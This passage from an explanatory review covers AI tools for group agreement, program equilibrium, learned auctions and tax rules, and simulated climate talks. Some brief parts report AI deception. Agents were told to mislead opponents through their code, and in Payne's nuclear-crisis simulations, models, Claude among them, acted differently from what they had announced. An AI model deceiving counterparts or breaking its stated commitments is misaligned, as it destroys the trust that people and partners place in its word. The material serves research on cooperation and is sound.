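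Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how errors weaken the guarantee. They also allowed statements of different lengths, with a word limit for the whole slate. Let β be the largest error in a predicted rating. A generated statement may also fall short by δ rating points, win only a fraction γ of the supporters it could have had, or come from a search that covers only a fraction μ of the permitted length. A modified process then rules out complaints from groups that are at least

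1/(γμ) times the usual size

and whose members all fall short of the rating they could have had by more than

2β + δ points

If β is 1, δ is 0, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1, the guarantee protects groups of 25 instead of 20, and only against losses of more than two points. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no process can improve on 2β + δ.

The formula uses the largest error, but the GPT-4o test measured the average error. If one prediction could be off by three points, 2β would be 6, the full length of the scale, and the guarantee would rule nothing out. Accuracy on abortion is also weak evidence of accuracy on an unfamiliar subject, because Americans have argued about abortion for decades and GPT-4o was presumably trained on much of what they wrote. As with the Habermas Machine, the ability to interpret people's answers still comes from training.

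Fish and colleagues suggest a check that would reduce this dependence by using participants' own ratings instead of the model's predictions. Participants could rate one another's statements along with the finished slate, and adopt the slate only if the ratings showed no violation.

### One statement that minorities can accept

A slate can contain statements that contradict one another, so it doesn't help parties who need a single text. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for choosing a single statement. Under its rule, a group with a share s of the members can block a statement if all of them prefer more than a share 1 − s of the possible statements to it. For example, a group of 30% must prefer more than 70% of the alternatives. The statements that no group can block form the "proportional veto core".

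In the earlier example, three people rated draft X 7, 7 and 1 and draft Y 5, 5 and 4, and the Habermas Machine's election picks X. If a model writes drafts like Y nine times in ten and like X once, the third person prefers 90% of the drafts to X. Because that person is one-third of the group, preferring more than two-thirds of the drafts is enough to block X. The other two cannot block Y, because they prefer only 10% of the drafts to it.

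To find such a statement, a program collects drafts from the model, picks a person at random, removes that person's least favourite draft, and repeats until one draft is left. With enough drafts, the last one is very likely to be in the core or close to it, and the number of drafts needed doesn't depend on the number of people. But the mix of drafts determines which statements a group can block. If the model had mostly written drafts like X, the two people who like X could have blocked Y, so the parties would have to trust whoever chose the model and the prompt.

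Chooi and colleagues tested their approach with voters simulated by GPT-5-mini. They scored each statement by its distance from the core, where 0 is the best possible score. The table shows average scores for statements about abortion.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes by a sample of voters | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model writes a statement after reading voter descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
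| Model writes a statement knowing only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

With mixed voters, the model's idea of common ground was close to the core even when the model had no information about them. With conservative voters, the model given only the topic did worse than a random choice, while the veto procedure worked as well as it had with mixed voters. General knowledge from text was a reasonable substitute for asking people only when the group resembled the population the model had learned about. AI companies or governments in a first negotiation may not resemble that population. However, a language model generated the voters, so a test with people could give different numbers.

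### Agents that can read each other's code

Even a fair agreement is of little use if the parties then break it. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both players are tempted to defect, and they get 1 each instead of 3.

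Unlike people, computer programs can read each other's code before acting. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Two programs are in a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore rational even in one round, with no history and no court to enforce it.

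This program is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote their own software would never produce identical code, so they would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Its choice therefore depends on what the other program does rather than how that program's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that such programs can cooperate without being copies of each other and never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

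Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the theorem by taking P to be the statement that the programs cooperate. If there were a proof of P, the programs would find it and cooperate, making P true. Anyone can establish this if-then statement by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so the programs find the proof and cooperate.

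Real programs can't search forever, but the result also holds for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, as long as that limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since formalised the theory of such programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A program could also simulate the other program and copy its move, but if both did this, the simulations would never end. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates and copies. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, which takes 100 steps on average. That cooperation is then copied back up the chain, so both programs cooperate. With the payoffs above, a program that cooperates with probability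 p against an opponent that cooperates with probability q has an expected payoff of 1 − p + 3q. Against the simulating program, q is 0.01 + 0.99p, so the expected payoff is 1.03 + 1.97p. This is highest when p is 1, so the best reply is to cooperate.

Language models may be able to read code well enough for less formal versions of this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

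Even 88% accuracy might be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose each side misjudges the other 12% of the time, in either direction, and cooperates when it expects cooperation. Two such players expect 1 − 0.88 + 3 × 0.88 = 2.76 each, while a player who always defects against one of them expects 1 + 3 × 0.12 = 1.36. But a defector would have reason to write code designed to be misread, and the programs in this test were not designed that way. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive their opponents through their code. Those agents did not do much better than the opponents they were trying to fool, but they had only ten rounds of rewriting to learn.

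Players still need to coordinate under program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note, so the players have to expect each other to submit cooperative programs. Each player also has to be sure that the code it read is the code that will run. A company could show its partners one program and run another, and the partners could not detect the switch from any proof about the first.

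## Rules learned from simulated people

Economists have found rules with proven guarantees, such as VCG, for only some problems. In 1981 Roger Myerson worked out which auction earns a seller the most from a single item. More than 40 years later, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) still described the case of two bidders and two items as only partly solved. When nobody can derive a good rule, researchers can search for one by computer. They simulate the participants, try a rule on them, measure the outcome and adjust the rule.

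### Auctions trained to discourage lying

In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) built RegretNet, an auction made of neural networks. One network takes everyone's bids and assigns the items. A second sets each bidder's payment, which is never more than the bidder's stated value for the items. Training adjusts both networks to raise the seller's revenue.

Revenue alone would be a bad goal. An auction that charged winners their full bids would look very profitable if bidders were honest, but real bidders would bid less. Dütting and colleagues therefore also measure each bidder's regret, the most that bidder could gain by lying while the other bids stay the same. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 10 and the only other bid is 6. If the winner pays their own bid, an honest bid of 10 wins but gains nothing, while a bid just above 6 gains almost 4, so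 the regret is about 4. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, the honest bidder pays 6 and couldn't gain more by lying, so the regret is 0.

Write vᵢ for bidder i's true values, v₋ᵢ for the other bidders' values, and uᵢ for what bidder i gains. Then

regretᵢ = average of [ max over v′ of uᵢ(v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ]

where v′ is any report the bidder could make and the average is over many possible sets of bidders. Training looks for networks that

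maximise average revenue, subject to regretᵢ = 0 for every bidder i

In practice, training reduces regret to almost zero. RegretNet came very close to the best possible auction on problems with known answers. It also found high-revenue auctions for problems with no known theoretical solution, including one with five bidders and ten items.

Dütting and colleagues proved how far these results carry over to new bidders. If the program trains on L sets of bidders' values, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

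average true regret ≤ average measured regret + 2Δ_L + C√(log(1/δ)/L)

Here C is a constant, and Δ_L depends on how many different auctions the networks can represent. The extra terms shrink as L grows, and the last one halves when L quadruples. A similar bound holds for revenue.

The bound assumes that the new bidders' values come from the same probability distribution as those used in training. The test on held-out peace agreements had the same limit, since more cases of one kind gave no evidence about another. An auction trained on advertisers' bids might have almost no regret among advertisers but a lot among AI companies bidding for something nobody has sold before, such as permits to train larger models. VCG's proof holds for any values, so it doesn't have this limit.

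The measured regret can also be too low, because the program looks for a bidder's best lie by improving a trial lie in small steps and may miss a better one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) warns that the measured regret can then be substantially lower than the actual regret, and proposes a better way to direct the search. The bound doesn't correct this error because it is calculated from the measured regret.

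### Workers who adapt as taxes change

RegretNet requires information about what bidders might want, but not a model of how they behave, because its training aims to make honesty their best choice. Designing tax policy does require such a model, because people respond to taxes by working more, less or differently. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tried to learn a tax policy in a small simulated economy. Four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Some earn more per house than others. Each worker's reward rises with money and falls with labour. A planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the workers.

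The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning. The workers learn what pays best under the current taxes, and the planner learns which taxes give the best result once the workers have responded. The researchers scored the result by multiplying total income by equality. They defined equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

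Learning at both levels at once is unstable, because every change in taxes also changes what the workers should do. In a second paper, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) explain that they introduced labour costs and then taxes gradually, and made the taxes highly random at first. The workers therefore knew how to respond to a wide range of taxes before the planner began to optimise them.

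The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In the 2020 study, the learned policy scored 16% higher than Saez's. In the 2021 study, it scored 12% higher with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. The researchers also tested the planner in a much simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, where the right answer is known, and it arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula.

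The formula does worse in the larger economy partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on large incomes led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, so the poorest workers, who sold these materials, earned less. Workers also learned, without being programmed to, to reduce their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes.

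In 2020 Zheng and colleagues also tested learned taxes on people in the United States, who played in groups of four for real money. They turned off trading because they could not design a usable interface, and divided the income thresholds by three because people earned less than the simulated workers. The participants faced a fixed tax schedule that had done about as well as Saez's in simulation. It did about as well as Saez's with people too, but it beat Saez's and two other systems on a measure that gives more weight to people with less money. The 16% advantage came from a planner that could change the taxes every period, and the researchers did not test that planner on people.

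Unlike the simulated workers, people also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped each other in corners. The lack of trading may explain some of this, but the difference shows that a simulation can leave out behaviour that matters. Another problem, raised by Tacchetti and colleagues, is that the original study's taxes exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. Few governments would consider such a policy.

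### Letting players vote on the rule

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, based their simulated people on records of real ones. They studied an investment game in which four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. One player gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 1.6/4 = 0.4 of a coin, so each player is tempted to let the others contribute.

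The researchers compared three familiar rules. The table shows what each rule would pay out if the richer player contributed 5 of 10 coins and the others each contributed both of their coins, which makes a fund of 17.6.

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
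| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Every rule had a drawback. When shares were equal, contributions fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule encouraged contributions but preserved the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player contributed less when the others were poorer.

To look for a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks on about 4,000 records from earlier participants to predict a person's next contribution from everything that had happened in the game so far. A separate formula predicted these "virtual players'" votes from how much each rule paid them relative to their starting coins. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the virtual players' votes. They tested it on real people, added the new data and repeated the process.

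In the final tests, new participants played ten rounds under each of two rules. Nobody explained the rules to them, so they had to learn from experience. They then voted on which rule to use in a last set of paid rounds.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule learned from "rational" virtual players | 57.2% |
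| Human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The two rules were also close in popularity. When starting wealth was most unequal, the learned rule got 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result not reliably different from a tie. The human referees, who were earlier players with about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote they won, gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large part of what they had.

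The comparison with "rational" virtual players is the most direct evidence on whether a system needs human examples. These players learned to maximise their own payoffs without any records of people. The rule learned from them paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the fourth. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two learned rules did equally well. Fictitious co-play produced good partners in Overcooked without human data, but here human data made a clear difference when players started out unequal.

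Democratic AI is good evidence that a program can find a rule nobody has used before and that new people will prefer it. But the game was familiar, because the virtual players had learned from thousands of people playing it under other rules. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule trained to win majority votes could neglect minorities. A company that expected to be outvoted on a pact would have little reason to join.

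### A pool that can run out

In the investment game, players start each round with the same number of coins whatever happened before. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which earlier choices matter more. A planner hands out resources from a pool of up to 200 units. Each of four players keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. Players must return about 71% (1/1.4) of what they receive to keep the pool steady. The game ends if the pool empties.

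When the planner gave everyone equal amounts, the pool usually collapsed, and only 5% of games finished with all four players still taking part. When it gave more to players who had returned more, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players. Someone who returned nothing once received nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return.

The researchers trained a planner on virtual players to maximise the players' earnings. It learned to exclude people who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then tempt them back with a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller. With real people, this planner produced about 150% more for the players than the best of the simpler rules. Under the planner, 65% of games lasted to the end, more than half of them with all four players.

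Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of this study, describe how they turned what the planner had learned into a rule that people could understand. If R is the size of the pool, the rule divides a fraction

w = (R/200)²²

of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned last time. When the pool holds 190 units, w is 0.32, so about a third goes out in equal shares. At 100 units, w is practically zero. The pool can therefore recover before the rule gives much to people who returned little.

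This formula produced about as much for real players as the learned planner did, with less inequality. A retrained planner later produced somewhat more, but players still preferred the formula and judged it fairer and easier to understand. Companies would presumably also find it easier to agree to a formula than to a neural network whose decisions they can't predict.

In the last experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their total gains rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. People evidently did not learn to exploit the planner, at least over three games.

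### Why old data mislead about new rules

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when the rules change, so data collected under one policy can be a poor guide to the effects of another. This is now called the Lucas critique. Suppose each AI company voluntarily reports about 50 safety incidents a year, and a government decides to charge $1 million per reported incident. Based on past reports, the government would expect to collect about $50 million a year from each company. But the charge gives companies a reason to report less, and the past reports were made when there was no charge. If the government had only redesigned the reporting form, 50 would probably still have been a fair estimate. Past data are therefore most misleading for the newest rules, which are also the ones people would most like help with.

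Zheng and colleagues found a related problem in their own simulation. They used records of the workers' taxes and incomes to estimate how strongly incomes responded to taxes, and got 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best when they assumed a value of about 3. The difference came largely from the workers' effects on one another, which the usual estimate leaves out.

In their 2021 paper, Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because its simulated workers adapt to each new policy. This answers only part of the critique. The simulated workers don't repeat old habits, but real people may adapt differently from them, as they did when they blocked one another. The rule that Koster and colleagues trained on rational players failed for much the same reason.

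Virtual players trained on human records have the opposite weakness. They resemble people, but only people living under the old rules. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox because researchers need good models of people to find a good rule, but can't build those models until people have lived under it. They warn that such models can perform quite poorly outside their training data.

Still, imitating people is better than assuming they will always do the same thing. The virtual players learned how contributions change with what a player receives and what others do, so they can respond to a new rule if it creates situations like those in the records. They are less likely to predict a sudden shift in the whole group. Tacchetti and colleagues cite telephones, which spread much faster once enough people had one. A safety pact might spread the same way if most companies would join only after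 their main rivals had.

### Ways to reduce the problem

Researchers can collect new data as the rule changes, as *HCMD-zero* (2022) does for the investment game. It starts with a random rule, records how people play and vote, trains virtual players on all the data so far, improves the rule and repeats the cycle with new people. The virtual players therefore never have to predict behaviour under a rule very different from the last one. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, after about seven cycles the rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

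Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a similar cycle for economic policy. Participants would first vote on the planner's goal, such as total income or equality, and the planner could then change the rules only by a limited amount before the next vote. They leave open whether people would vote honestly. The limit on each change would help with the Lucas critique, because each new rule would stay close to one people had already experienced.

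Another approach separates what changes with the rules from what doesn't. A worker's skill probably stays the same when taxes rise, even if their hours change. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, trained a program to infer such hidden traits from behaviour. One part uses the record of a complete game to find traits that help predict what each participant did next. A second part learns to make the same inferences from the beginning of a game, so the planner can use them while play continues.

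This method got better results with less data than earlier methods in simulations of taxation, team coordination and choosing a site for a public facility. However, the simulated participants had fixed traits by design. Real people's preferences may be harder to infer, and a new rule may change them.

### How well simulated people predict real ones

In the 2025 study of the shared pool, Koster and colleagues directly tested how well simulated people match real ones under unfamiliar rules. The virtual players had learned from games in which the planner used various mixtures of equal and proportional division. The researchers then compared their behaviour with that of new human players under the learned planner, which followed neither pattern. The virtual players closely matched the real ones in how much they earned, how unequal their earnings were, how many stayed active and how long the pool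 lasted.

Before anyone had played under the formula, they also predicted that it would do about as well as the planner. That prediction was correct, but it was an easier test. In any single round, the formula is one of the mixtures the virtual players had learned from, and the only new feature is the mixture's dependence on the size of the pool. The learned planner is stronger evidence because it temporarily excluded people and then won them back.

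Even so, every rule in the study was a way of dividing one pool among four strangers who could not talk to one another. Participants in a real agreement could bargain, form alliances or propose a different rule. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines one complication, a network in which every participant is also a local pool. The simulations predicted that games under the learned planner would last 271 rounds on average if nobody stopped them. The human games ended after 40 rounds, so nobody knows whether that prediction is right.

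Language models could stand in for people even when there are no records of the game, which would make them more useful for new kinds of agreement. Two studies from 2026 suggest caution. In *Cooperate to Compete*, people kept their word less often than language agents did, and in a study by Aharon and colleagues, people often chose different answers from the models. A planner trained on such models might rely too heavily on promises or on everyone noticing the same option. Neither study tested how people and models respond to a change in the rules, so they are only indirect evidence about the Lucas critique.

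Tacchetti and colleagues also point out that participants who know a program is learning from their behaviour could change it to influence the rule, and that someone might train a program to disrupt a learned rule once it is in use. Online volunteers playing for a few pounds have little reason to do either. An AI company would have much more at stake, and might cooperate less during a trial to get better terms from the final rule.

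In the experiments, researchers could catch this by testing each rule on hundreds of new people. It would be harder to catch with leading AI companies, because there are only a few and nobody can recruit a fresh set to test a rule before the existing ones adopt it. Simulated climate negotiations have the same problem, since there is no second set of countries.

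## First agreements between states and companies

A new kind of treaty or industry pact combines most of the difficulties in the earlier experiments. The stakes are high, the parties have reasons to hide what they want, and nobody has listed the options. But the negotiators' work divides into steps. They have to find terms worth discussing, learn something about one another's positions, choose who gets what, commit themselves, and check that everyone complies. Even if the agreement as a whole is unprecedented, there may be good precedents for some of these steps.

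### What the Montreal Protocol could copy

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. No earlier treaty had made countries around the world cut back a widely used group of industrial chemicals, but many of the protocol's parts were familiar.

| Step | What negotiators could copy | What they had to work out |
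|---|---|---|
| Finding options | National limits, such as the US ban on most CFC spray cans | One limit for several chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each destroys |
| Sharing private information | An accounting firm that collected manufacturers' confidential figures and published only totals | National figures for a common base year |
| Choosing a split | Equal percentage cuts, as in a 1985 treaty on sulphur | A ten-year delay for developing countries that used little |
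| Committing | Limits on trade with outsiders, as in the 1973 treaty on endangered species | A ban on buying CFCs from countries that had not joined |
| Verifying | Reports by each government on itself | A procedure for countries that fell short, which they left for later meetings |

Precedent also made agreement harder. The US had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the European Community had capped its capacity to make CFCs. Early in the talks, each side wanted a treaty modelled on its own policy, which would have cost it little and the other side a lot. As in the second restaurant game, both wanted an agreement, but each preferred its own version.

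An AI system that had read every treaty up to 1987 could plausibly have suggested much of the middle column, though precedents are easier to spot in hindsight. At the time, someone had to notice that a rule about trade in endangered species might also work for refrigerants.

### Finding terms worth discussing

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI tools that together cover all five steps. The tool Forethought considers most achievable would help groups find common ground by privately interviewing 3 to 300 people, mapping where they agree and disagree, and revising its proposals until they had broad support. Forethought cites the Habermas Machine as an early version that people found useful. Another tool would read a draft charter or treaty, predict how parties might exploit its rules, and suggest safer wording.

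People preparing for climate negotiations have already tried something like the first tool. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), the founders of the startup ComplexChaos describe a project in which participants used AI to generate questions, bring out overlooked views and combine their contributions. The founders say this helped participants find shared ground faster, but they were describing their own product, and preparing for talks is easier than concluding them. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *AI*, organisers have also used AI deliberation tools in UN consultations and national dialogues.

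Several other projects supply a model with precedents. TBIJ (2024), an investigative news organisation, describes Akord.ai, a chatbot trained on 1,500 documents about Sudan, with a focus on past peace agreements. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs the Strategic Headwinds project on Ukraine. IADS reports that White House security officials gave the project guidance and that CSIS sped up the work once peace talks had begun. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* argues that such a system's value depends on the quality of its data and the order of the questions, as well as on the model.

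Training on precedents can correct a model's basic misunderstandings. When CSIS researchers asked one system about "deterrence in the Arctic", its answer treated deterrence as policing and included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025). Benjamin Jensen, who worked on the project, concluded that such systems need training on peace treaties and diplomatic cables. Training on more treaties would probably have fixed that mistake, but it would not show whether a model can suggest terms that no treaty contains.

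*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts. The models recommended an action from a fixed list, and in the arms-control scenarios the only choices were to cooperate or not. The researchers then repeated a few prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. This was an obvious option missing from the list, but not a new one, since diplomats have made conditional offers for centuries.

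Advice can also do harm. IFIT, an organisation that works on peace negotiations, found in a July 2025 study that all the major language models gave dangerous advice about conflicts.

### Trusting a mediator and a rival

In Forethought's plan for automated negotiation, each party speaks frankly to its own AI delegate. The delegates then work through a neutral mediator, which receives private information and searches for deals without passing it on. The accounting firm that added up CFC production did a much simpler version of the mediator's job. No mechanism can make honesty the best strategy in every case without losing some good deals, so Forethought hopes for a mediator that parties would rarely benefit from misleading. It acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes talks does not exist yet, and suggests starting with questions such as where to set an office thermostat.

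Neutrality is another problem. Tech and Social Cohesion describes how AI answers about conflicts changed with the language of the question. For example, death estimates were higher when the question was in Arabic. Two governments consulting the same model in their own languages could therefore start from different facts.

Delegates also have to judge how far to trust the other side's statements. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The actions matched the announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once a crisis had reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had announced.

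A rival that judged Claude by its conduct in small matters would have been badly wrong about its conduct in large ones. Companies hoping to build up to a major pact through minor arrangements, such as a common format for incident reports, could make the same mistake about each other. A company's good record on the format may be weak evidence of how it would behave when a breach could put it ahead.

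The models in Payne's games never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Their most accommodating action was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of choices. Each game was a contest with a winner, so the models had less reason to compromise than negotiators who can all gain from a treaty. Developers have since released stronger models. Even so, a model that never makes concessions would be a poor delegate to talks in which both sides must make them.

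### Two fair rules and no deal

Two agents can fail to agree even when both are honest and want a deal. Suppose two countries negotiate through systems built by different companies, and only two deals are possible. One is worth 9 to country A and 2 to country B, and the other is worth 4 to each. Without a deal, both get nothing.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The products are 9 × 2 = 18 and 4 × 4 = 16, so Nash's rule selects the first deal. A rule of equal gains selects the second. If A's system will accept only the deal selected by Nash's rule and B's only the one with equal gains, they reach no deal and both countries get 0, although either deal would have left both better off.

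Both rules are reasonable. Nash's rule doesn't depend on the units each country uses to measure its gains, because doubling all of A's numbers doubles both products and leaves their order unchanged. The equal-gains rule requires comparing A's benefits with B's, which is hard to do across countries, but it protects a party that might otherwise get very little.

Offering a lottery between the two deals doesn't end the dispute. If p is the chance of the first deal, A expects 4 + 5p and B expects 4 − 2p. The product of these payoffs is highest at p = 0.6, where A expects 7 and B expects 2.8. A's system would now propose that lottery, while B's would still demand the second deal for certain.

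Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that two AI systems with different fairness rules could fail to reach a deal even if they were more intelligent. Refusing unfair offers can be sensible because it makes a system harder to exploit. A system might also pick up the habit in training or by imitating people. Trying to agree on a fairness rule would create another bargaining problem, since each rule favours one of the systems.

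People raised in different places also disagree about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which average offers among Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%. Across 15 small-scale societies, the averages ranged from 25% to 57%. Developers who train their systems separately might unintentionally produce similar differences.

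Torges thinks developers should coordinate before their systems are in charge, either by training them in compatible ways or by building one system together. This might be easier now, because developers don't yet know which rule would favour them. Torges grants that advanced systems might reason their way to a shared rule, but sees no guarantee that they would.

This argument relies on simple models and human analogies, and nobody knows how rigid real systems would be about fairness. The argument also matters less if people can overrule the systems. The Montreal negotiators gave up their preferred formulas when they saw that insisting on them would prevent an agreement, and AI delegates would need instructions that let them do the same.

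### Commitments in simulated climate talks

Parties that have agreed to a split still have to keep to it. Researchers have studied this with RICE-N, a simulation of the climate and the world economy in which 27 regions use reinforcement learning to maximise their own consumption. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to compare rules for negotiation. The simulation takes the place of real examples because there has been no successful global climate agreement to learn from.

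*AI4GCC* (Wozny, Renting and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version to test a "climate club". Every five simulated years, regions propose how much to cut emissions, on a scale up to 9. Each region must then meet the highest level it has accepted. Club members also put a tariff on goods from regions that do less. The minimum tariff is 10 minus the exporter's level, so a region at level 7 pays at least 3 when it sells to a club at level 9. The table shows how much the simulated world warmed over about a century.

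| Rules | Temperature rise |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.43°C |
| Club whose members may break their commitments | 3.20°C |
| Club whose members can't break their commitments | 2.09°C |

In the last row, the program removed any action that would break an agreement. Real countries have no such constraint. Letting members break commitments added 1.11°C, which cancelled almost half of the club's benefit.

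The same team then found more serious faults in the simulation. Another paper titled *AI4GCC* (Renting, Wozny and colleagues, 2023) showed that a different set of negotiation rules worked better after almost no training than after a great deal. Each region had to meet the most ambitious of the many proposals it had accepted. If a region accepts 27 random proposals, each equally likely to be at any of ten levels, the chance that at least one is at the top level is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or 94%. Untrained regions would therefore commit to large cuts by accident, and the program would enforce them.

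Tariffs didn't work as intended either. They left the targeted region's reward unchanged and slightly lowered that of the region that imposed them. Cutting off trade made every region better off. The regions therefore had no way to put pressure on one another, and Renting and colleagues concluded that any apparent skill at negotiating probably came from chance or the forced commitments.

These criticisms apply to the version from a 2023 competition. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the club and a simpler system of talks in pairs both reduced warming considerably, with little loss of production. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the club as self-sustaining in the settings tested, but repeats the researchers' warning that its tariffs could act as a tax on developing regions unless richer ones shared money or technology.

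RICE-N's designers borrowed the idea of the club from a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus and from the European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports. The simulation was useful because it let them try out an arrangement with no track record, but people had already thought of it.

Countries could also make each promise depend on the others. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) suggests that each country pass a law committing it to act if others do enough. A companion paper, *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (2023), sets out a rule for choosing the actions. Each country submits pairs of numbers, each giving an action and the threshold that others must reach before the country will take it. The rule then selects the largest set of actions that meets everyone's conditions.

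Suppose three countries, A, B and C, each offer to cut 10% if the other two cut at least 10%. Each also makes a second offer if the other two cut at least 20%: A would cut 30%, and B and C would cut 20%. The largest cuts consistent with these offers are 30% for A and 20% each for B and C. If C withdrew its second offer, all three would fall back to 10%, so C can't keep its own cut small and still benefit from large cuts by the others.

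The Montreal Protocol had a simpler version of this condition. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. But a legislature can repeal a conditional law, so someone still has to notice when a country stops complying.

### Checking compliance without revealing secrets

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments reported their own figures. AI companies may have to disclose much more, because a limit on a model's abilities means little unless someone can examine the model. Companies will not want rivals to examine their models.

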